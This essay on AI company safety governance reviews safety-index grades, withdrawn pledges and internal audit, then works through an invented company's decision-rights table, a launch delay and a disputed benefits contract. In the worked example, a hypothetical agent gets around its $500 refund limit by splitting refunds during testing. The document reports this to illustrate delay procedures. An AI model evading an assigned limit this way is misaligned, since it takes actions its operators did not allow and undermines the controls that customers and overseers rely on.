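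Small grade changes between editions probably mean little. OpenAI fell from a C+ to a C in about seven months, and Meta rose from a D to a D+, but the panel had gained a member and the Index had two new indicators. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) announced the previous edition, which covered eight companies, and its title also describes the new edition's findings.

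### Whether companies kept their promises

A framework only helps if the company follows it, so it would be useful to know how often companies keep their commitments. The 2025 study of eight commitments made to the White House found that companies differed greatly in how well they kept them, but it also relied on what the companies disclosed.

Some promises are easy to check, such as the one a group of AI companies made at a 2024 summit in Seoul to publish safety frameworks. SaferAI found that 12 had done so and six, including Mistral and Zhipu AI (the company behind Z.ai), had not. As of the July 2026 Index, Mistral and Z.ai still had no framework. xAI published a framework that committed it to sharing test results, but then released its Grok 4 model without a *model card*, the document that normally reports them.

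Promises about what a company will do in an emergency are harder to assess, because the emergency may never come or the company may withdraw the promise first. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models became too dangerous. A count of broken promises would miss all four cases, as well as Google's weapons pledge, which the company probably kept until it deleted it. Assessors should therefore record which promises companies have removed since the last edition, as well as which ones they broke.

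### What staff say happens to objections

Interviews with employees provide evidence that can't be found in published documents. The best-known interview studies predate the current safety frameworks. For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Sanna Ali and colleagues interviewed technology workers whose job was to bring ethics into product development. These workers struggled to get attention for ethics in companies organised around product launches, and to show results when managers rewarded what could be measured. Frequent reorganisations broke up the relationships they relied on. People who raised concerns often took a personal risk.

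In another 2023 study, David Gray Widder and colleagues surveyed 115 software practitioners and interviewed 21. The practitioners' worries ranged from simple bugs to whether their industry should exist. Financial insecurity and company incentives limited what they could do about these worries, even though software engineers have more bargaining power than most employees.

These studies describe ethics and software work in general, and people who agree to such interviews may be unusually frustrated. Still, the pattern is recognisable in 2026. The two OpenAI employees who warned executives about monitoring easily found the right people, but the answer they got was about the release schedule.

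The AI Whistleblower Initiative, which supports people at AI companies who want to report risks, more recently surveyed employees of leading developers about going to the government instead. According to Transformer, every respondent was "not very confident" or "not confident at all" that the government would understand their concerns and act on them. People who answer a whistleblowing group's survey are probably more worried than their colleagues. Still, the unanimity is striking, and a legal right to contact the attorney general is less useful to someone who doesn't expect the government to act.

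### The case for internal audit

Outside assessors mostly see what companies publish, and employees who see more may be afraid to speak. An internal auditor, who answers to the board, not management, could look at the records without risking their job.

Gomez and colleagues divide what such a unit could examine into three levels:

| Level | What the auditors check | Cost and disruption |
|---|---|---|
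| Model | Whether tests for dangerous capabilities are valid and filters work | High, because it takes scarce specialists and can hold up a release |
| System | Whether access controls, monitoring and incident response work in practice | Medium, because ordinary IT and security auditors have many of the skills |
| Governance | Whether decision rights, escalation routes and override controls work | Low, because established audit methods exist |

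A system audit might have caught Anthropic's missing filters much sooner, since it would test whether safeguards are running for every group of users. A governance auditor could check, for each of the last ten releases, who approved it, whether that person had the authority, and what happened to every written objection. This work requires little knowledge of machine learning. If done in time, such an audit would have given OpenAI's board a chance to learn about the warnings before July.

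Audits are hard to time. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that a major model comes out roughly every 110 days, so three could be released between annual audits. Continuous auditing would interrupt the safety and development teams, who are already short of time. Findings about a model also go out of date quickly as people discover new ways around its safeguards. Governance rules change more slowly, so checking them annually makes more sense.

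The other main problem is access. Auditors can judge much more if they can read code, logs and unreleased test results, but each additional person with that access could leak the material. The paper suggests giving auditors different levels of access, letting them inspect the most sensitive material only in a controlled environment, and limiting how long they can see it. It also argues for combining an internal head of audit, who would know the company, with outside specialists, who would bring skills and some independence.

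Internal audit's independence is hardest to secure when a company's founders dominate the board. If the board usually defers to the chief executive, the head of audit may learn to do the same. There is also little direct evidence that internal audit would make AI companies safer, since few seem to have tried it for AI risk. Seven of the 12 frameworks in the SaferAI study don't mention internal audit, including OpenAI's, Meta's and Amazon's.

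Illinois's external audits won't remove the need for an internal unit. The audits will happen once a year and check compliance with the published framework, while an internal unit could investigate a complaint the week it arrives and cover matters the framework leaves out. A company could start with the governance audit, which is the cheapest of the three and needs the least access to secrets. If the auditors couldn't find out who had approved the last few releases, the board would learn of that important gap before paying for the harder tests.

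## A worked example: rules for a delayed launch and a disputed contract

Larkfield is an invented company with 400 employees. It trains AI models and sells them as office agents, which can read a customer's files and act in the customer's systems, for example by issuing a refund. Its rules are illustrative and untested, and all its figures are invented.

Larkfield has a chief executive, a head of safety with a team of 12, and a board of five. The three directors who don't work for the company form its risk committee.

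### What the official guidance leaves open

The best-known voluntary guidance comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Its *AI RMF Core* (2023) recommends that companies document who does what in managing AI risk and that executives take responsibility for the decisions. It also recommends assigning responsibility for deciding whether development or deployment goes ahead, and for switching off a system that doesn't behave as intended. *Manage*, part of NIST's companion playbook, describes situations that may require switching a system off, such as a new risk that the company can't reduce in time, and suggests setting criteria for putting the system back into use.

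This guidance doesn't specify who makes the final decision, who can veto it or how long anyone has to answer. Companies may use "as many – or as few" of the playbook's suggestions as they like, and NIST is revising the guidance.

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for managing AI, and companies can be certified as meeting it. It calls for defined roles and a process for reporting concerns, according to ISMS.online, which sells compliance software. But IAPP's *ISO standard offers AI Management System template* describes the standard as "light on detail". According to the Cloud Security Alliance, a company selects which of the 38 controls in the standard's annex apply and justifies leaving out the others.

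NIST has also mapped its framework to a final draft of the ISO standard. The mapping links the decision on whether to proceed to the controls on development, testing and use, but not to the clause on roles and authorities. A company could follow both documents and still have two executives who each think, a week before a launch, that the decision is theirs.

Many companies try to prevent this with a responsibility chart, usually a RACI chart, which lists who is *responsible* for doing the work, who is *accountable* for the result, who must be *consulted* and who must be *informed*. *GOVERN Function*, an unofficial guide to the NIST framework, recommends one for AI. A RACI chart works well for dividing up tasks but is less useful in a dispute because it has no column for a veto or a deadline, so Larkfield adds both.

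### Larkfield's decision table

| Decision | Who proposes | Who must be heard | Who decides | Who can veto | Time limit, and what happens without an answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release a model or feature | Head of product | Legal, security, and any tester with a written doubt | Chief executive | Head of safety | 5 working days; no release |
| Delay a launch | Any employee | Heads of product and sales | Head of safety for up to 10 working days, then the risk committee | Nobody | 4 hours; the launch waits |
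| Restart after a delay | Head of product | The employee who raised the concern | Chief executive | Head of safety | 2 working days; the launch waits |
| Override a veto or delay | Chief executive | Head of safety and the employee who raised the concern | Risk committee, in writing, before the release | Nobody | 48 hours; the veto or delay stands |
| Make an exception in a contract | Head of sales | Legal, finance and the head of safety | Chief executive | The named owner of the limit | 5 working days; the limit stands |
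| Disclose material to an outside evaluator | The employee who has it | Legal | Head of the investigation | Head of security, for a short list of secrets | 1 working day; yes for ordinary material, no for sensitive material |

Everyone in the table has a deputy. Nobody can override a non-negotiable or make an exception to one.

Sharma proposes three tests for a company's board: whether someone has the authority to pause, whether the company can afford the delay, and whether bypassing the rules has consequences. The first test requires the company to specify who can pause, what evidence triggers a pause, what must change before a restart and who can override it. He also wants the reasons for any override recorded before the release, so that a chief executive can't wait until afterward to explain it.

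The head of safety can order a short delay on her own. This gives her time to look into a vague doubt, like those OpenAI's testers had about the GPT-4o update, without cancelling the launch. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) recommends that both technical staff and leaders be able to trigger an emergency pause. Larkfield gives its 400 employees a more limited power. Any of them can ask for a delay, and the launch waits until the head of safety answers, but they can't impose the two-week delay themselves.

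Her job also needs protection. The chief executive can't dismiss her or cut her pay without the risk committee's consent, and her bonus doesn't depend on launch dates.

Larkfield's head of product owns the risks of each product. If the head of safety owned them, she would be checking her own work. Companies often leave it unclear who owns these risks. For example, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found it unclear from Anthropic's policy whether its Responsible Scaling Officer owns all AI risks or only advises on them.

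### A safety team asks for more tests

Larkfield has promised twelve customers a new agent for next Tuesday at 9 a.m. The agent can issue refunds of up to $500. A week before the launch, a tester finds that in 3 of 200 trial runs it exceeded this limit by splitting a large refund into several small ones.

**Tuesday**

- **9:10 a.m.** The tester reports the problem and asks for more tests. A colleague on the safety team confirms receipt and saves the logs.
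- **10:30 a.m.** The head of safety hears from the heads of product and sales. The head of product argues that the trial was artificial and that customers' own systems would catch most bad refunds.
- **12:45 p.m.** The head of safety orders a delay, 25 minutes before her time runs out. Her note describes the problem, asks for 2,000 more runs and sets the condition for a restart: no split refunds in any of them.
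- **2:00 p.m.** The sales team tells all twelve customers that the launch may be up to two weeks late, and why.

**Wednesday**

- **10:00 a.m.** The chief executive asks the risk committee to override the delay.

**Thursday**

- **4:00 p.m.** The committee hears the chief executive, the head of safety and the tester. It upholds the delay, but a director asks whether the agent needs to issue refunds on its first day.

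**Friday**

- **11:00 a.m.** The head of product proposes launching without refunds. Nobody has a written doubt about that version, and the head of safety doesn't veto it.
- **3:00 p.m.** The chief executive approves it.

**The next Tuesday**

- **9:00 a.m.** The customers get the agent on the promised day, without refunds.

Four more split refunds then appear in the 2,000 runs. Engineers change the limit to cap the total an agent can refund to one person in a day, and they find no problems in another 2,000 runs. The refund feature launches seven working days late.

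Even 2,000 clean runs don't prove that the agent will never split a refund. If it did so in 0.15% of runs, there would still be a 5% chance of seeing none in 2,000 (0.9985^2000 ≈ 0.05). With only 200 runs, there would be the same chance of missing a rate of about 1.5%. The head of safety chose the number of runs before anyone knew the results, so the head of product can't call the tests sufficient halfway through, and the head of safety can't keep adding conditions. If she finds a different problem, she has to justify a new delay.

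A commentary from the National University of Singapore criticises Anthropic's call for an industry-wide slowdown for lacking this kind of condition. It asks what research would need to achieve before development could resume, and who would verify it. Those questions are much harder to answer for a whole industry than for a refund limit.

The chief executive did nothing wrong by asking for an override. The procedure gave him a way to challenge the delay without putting private pressure on the head of safety. It also brought in a director with no stake in the argument, who noticed a compromise.

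### What a 90-day delay would cost

The delay might have lasted much longer. Sharma suggests that boards ask the chief financial officer to model a 90-day delay before they approve a launch. He describes this as a stress test, not a standard length, to find out whether using the safeguard would cause a financial crisis. NIST's *Revision Now Available for Public Comment* (2026) announces draft guidance with a similar purpose. The guidance encourages organisations to express technology risks in financial terms so that executives can compare them with other risks.

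Larkfield starts with $30 million in cash. It expects the new agent to bring in $2 million a month. All figures are in millions of dollars.

| Three months | Launch on time | Launch 90 days late |
|---|---|---|
| Cash at the start | 30.0 | 30.0 |
| Income from existing products (3 × 10.0) | +30.0 | +30.0 |
| Income from the new agent (3 × 2.0) | +6.0 | 0 |
| Staff (3 × 8.0) | −24.0 | −24.0 |
| Computing (3 × 3.5) | −10.5 | −10.5 |
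| Other costs (3 × 1.5) | −4.5 | −4.5 |
| Compensation for late delivery (12 customers × 0.1) | 0 | −1.2 |
| Extra tests | 0 | −0.6 |
| **Cash at the end** | **27.0** | **19.2** |

The delay costs $7.8 million: $6 million in lost income, $1.2 million in compensation and $0.6 million for tests. The total excludes staff and computing, which cost the same either way, but Larkfield still has to pay for them while it waits.

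Larkfield could survive the $7.8 million loss alone, but its bank can demand immediate repayment of a loan if the company's cash falls below $20 million. A 90-day delay would leave its cash $0.8 million below that limit. The head of safety would have the authority to delay the launch, but the company couldn't afford a long delay.

This is fairly easy to fix three months before a launch and very hard a week before. Larkfield could write its sales contracts so that it owes no compensation for a safety delay. That would save $1.2 million and leave $20.4 million, just above the bank's minimum. It could also negotiate a lower minimum or postpone some hiring.

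The company also changes its launch bonuses. If they depended on the actual launch date, a tester who raised a doubt could cost her colleagues money, so Larkfield pays the bonuses on the original date whenever the head of safety orders a delay.

The estimate is probably too low, because it assumes that no customer leaves for a competitor. It also leaves out what the delay might save, such as the cost of thousands of wrong refunds.

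### If someone goes around the rules

Suppose that during the delay, the head of product quietly turns on refunds for one impatient customer. Sharma recommends telling the responsible board committee promptly, requiring a plan to correct the problem and setting clear consequences for unauthorised overrides. Larkfield's rules are:

- Anyone who discovers the breach tells the chair of the risk committee within 24 hours, and engineers turn the feature off immediately.
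- The executive responsible has ten working days to give the committee a plan for preventing a repeat.
- An executive who knowingly bypassed a delay or veto loses that year's bonus, and loses the job if it happens again. If it was the chief executive, the committee decides on the penalty.
- People who make an honest mistake and report it promptly face no penalty.

The last rule matters because people hide mistakes if they expect punishment.

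Losing a bonus won't deter a founder who owns a third of the company, but customers may have more influence. Sharma advises companies that buy AI to negotiate for notice when a promised protection materially changes, a right to have the problem fixed and, where feasible, a way out of the contract. Larkfield offers all three, so customers can act even if the board does nothing.

### Writing a non-negotiable

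Larkfield wants to promise that its software won't turn people down for benefits, insurance or credit without a human involved. Its marketing department writes a version that sounds good but commits the company to almost nothing.

| | Vague version | Precise version |
|---|---|---|
| The act | "We believe in meaningful human oversight of high-stakes decisions." | "Our software will not refuse, reduce or end a person's public benefits, insurance or credit unless a human has reviewed the case and had the power to change the result." |
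| The owner | "Responsibility belongs to all of us." | The general counsel, with the head of safety as deputy |
| Contracts | "Our values guide our partnerships." | Clause 7 of every customer contract, with a right for Larkfield to suspend the feature after a breach |
| Changes | "These principles will evolve." | A board vote and 60 days' public notice before any loosening; the board can tighten it immediately |
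| The record | None | A public page with every version and its date, the number of exceptions customers have asked for, and every breach found |

Almost any arrangement that involves a person could count as oversight, so it would be hard for Larkfield to break the vague version. An outsider with access to the records could check whether the company had kept the precise version.

A promise in a contract is harder to drop than a pledge on a web page, such as Google's pledge on weapons. Clause 7 also names one person at Larkfield and one at the customer, who have one working day to settle any question about what the clause covers.

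The precise version still allows a caseworker to approve 300 refusals an hour, since the caseworker has technically reviewed each one. Each month, Larkfield therefore asks customers for the average time per review and the share of results that reviewers changed. It can collect these figures without reading anyone's file, and it has reason to ask questions if a reviewer never changes a result.

Larkfield has only two non-negotiables. Before adopting each one, the board voted on whether it would lose the company's largest customer rather than break the rule. Three other proposals failed that vote and became ordinary limits.

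### A customer demands an exception

The largest customer is a state benefits agency that pays $18 million a year, 15% of Larkfield's current income. It has a backlog of 60,000 applications and wants the software to decide all of them. The agency has given Larkfield until 5 p.m. on Wednesday to remove clause 7. Otherwise it will announce at a press conference that the company is keeping money from poor families.

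**Monday**

- **8:30 a.m.** The demand reaches Larkfield's account manager.
- **8:50 a.m.** He replies that he has no authority to waive the clause and that the general counsel will call before noon.
- **9:30 a.m.** The general counsel meets the chief executive, the heads of sales and safety, the chief financial officer and the press officer. She confirms that clause 7 is a non-negotiable, so they spend the meeting on what else they could offer.
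- **11:30 a.m.** She calls the agency and learns that it expects to approve about 42,000 of the applications. Clause 7 restricts refusals, not approvals.
- **4:00 p.m.** Larkfield offers to build a feature that approves the clear cases, if it passes the usual release review. Caseworkers would decide the other 18,000 within 20 working days.

**Tuesday**

- **10:00 a.m.** The agency rejects the offer and repeats its threat.
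- **11:00 a.m.** The chief financial officer tells the risk committee what losing the contract would cost.
- **2:00 p.m.** The chief executive approves a short public statement containing the text of clause 7, the date Larkfield adopted it and the offer. He doesn't release it yet.
- **3:00 p.m.** The general counsel promises the agency that if it leaves, Larkfield will keep the service running for 90 days on the current terms, so that nobody's payments stop.

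**Wednesday**

- **5:00 p.m.** The deadline passes. Larkfield tells the agency that the offer is still open.

**Thursday**

- **11:00 a.m.** The agency holds its press conference.
- **11:15 a.m.** Larkfield publishes the statement and sends it to its staff and other customers.

The agency has 30 caseworkers who can each review 40 applications a day, or 1,200 in total. They would need 50 working days to review all 60,000 applications and 15 to review the remaining 18,000. The offer would save 35 of those 50 days without any exception to clause 7. This compromise would have been harder to find under the vague promise of "meaningful human oversight", because that phrase doesn't distinguish approvals from refusals.

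The 20-day limit is there because an application the software doesn't approve could otherwise sit in a queue for months, which for the applicant is much like a refusal. Wrong approvals can also hurt people if the agency later demands the money back, so the head of safety keeps her veto over the new feature.

Larkfield stays silent until Thursday because the agency might still accept the offer, and public positions are hard to retreat from. But unlike OpenAI's directors in 2023, Larkfield has its explanation ready.

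The rules also have to work if the agency cancels, which would lose Larkfield $1.5 million a month. The company could absorb that if nothing else went wrong. But if the agency stopped paying at the start of a 90-day launch delay, Larkfield would end the three months with $15.9 million, $4.1 million below the bank's minimum, even if it owed no compensation. Larkfield can afford to keep either promise but not both at once, so it should find about $4 million more or tell its board that it might have to break one of them.

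### Rehearsing the dispute

A company can find some of these weaknesses by practising. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) recommends drills for incidents in which AI agents take significant actions without being told to. It also recommends agreeing in advance how to score the severity of incidents, including near-misses. ("Super intelligence" is the US government's new term for AI, following an executive order in October 2026.) A company can rehearse disputes between people in much the same way.

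Larkfield holds a half-day exercise twice a year. A director plays the angry customer or the impatient chief executive, and the participants don't know the scenario beforehand. The exercise uses the real time limits and adds complications:

- The head of safety is on a flight, and her deputy has never ordered a delay.
- One of the three committee members can't be reached within 48 hours.
- An engineer has to turn off the refund feature for every customer, not just describe how it would work.
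- An outside evaluator asks for logs that contain a customer's data.

The evaluator is needed because a company is a poor judge of its own incident. *The first 72 hours after a frontier AI incident* advises an AI laboratory to reach a preliminary conclusion quickly, avoid treating its own account as final, and give an independent evaluator secure access to the evidence.

Larkfield also invites a customer to one exercise a year, because it is often unclear whether the developer or the customer should act first. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) still lists clarifying the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users as future work.

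Rehearsals can't reproduce the fear of losing real money, so people are braver in them than in a real dispute. Rehearsals are better at exposing practical failures, such as an out-of-date phone number, and questions nobody has asked. Before dismissing Altman, OpenAI's directors might have benefited from spending an hour imagining how the staff would react.

### Are such rules worth the trouble?

The most common complaint about these rules is that they slow everyone down, but Larkfield can avoid most of the delay by requiring full review only for updates that give an agent new powers or take it to a new kind of customer. Larkfield makes about 40 updates a year, and only about four do either. If all 40 waited five working days for approval, the waits would total 200 working days. If only those four need the full review, the total falls to 20 days, and a team leader can approve the rest the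 same day.

The US bank regulator takes a similar approach. Its guidance for examiners suggests stricter controls where a failure could have worse consequences, however sophisticated the technology is (OCC, 2026). A simple agent that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. But a company could still put an update in the wrong category. The GPT-4o update must have looked routine too, so Larkfield lets any tester send an update to full review by writing down a doubt.

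A more serious objection is that the rules could exist on paper without affecting decisions. Certification doesn't rule this out. AIQI's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) about ISO/IEC 42001* says that a new organisation may be able to seek certification before it is fully operating, provided it can show suitable procedures and governance structures. Having these in place is weak evidence of what the organisation will do when a launch is at stake.

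Larkfield's own record is better evidence. Every quarter, the risk committee gets a list of delays, vetoes and overrides. If the head of safety hasn't delayed anything in two years, either the products have been unusually good or she doesn't feel able to use her authority, and the committee should find out which. But the written rules would stay the same if Larkfield's shareholders replaced all three committee members with the chief executive's friends, and no table of decision rights can make directors stand up to someone they always agree with.

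The rules could also bind the company to a mistake. Safety policies usually account for this risk. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* notes that developers may update their policies as they understand the risks better. Larkfield can also change any of its rules, but loosening a non-negotiable takes at least 60 days, which is longer than the deadline in most customers' ultimatums.

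That delay could do harm if, for example, thieves begin taking over benefit accounts and the agency wants the software to stop suspicious payments within seconds. Clause 7 arguably forbids this, because stopping a payment reduces someone's benefits before a human has looked at the case. For 60 days, the agency would have to keep staff on call around the clock, and some people would still lose money. Larkfield could add an emergency exception, but the next customer with a deadline would call its own problem an emergency. If the board finds 60 days of such harm unacceptable, it should change clause 7 from a non-negotiable rule to an ordinary limit, which the chief executive can waive if the general counsel agrees.
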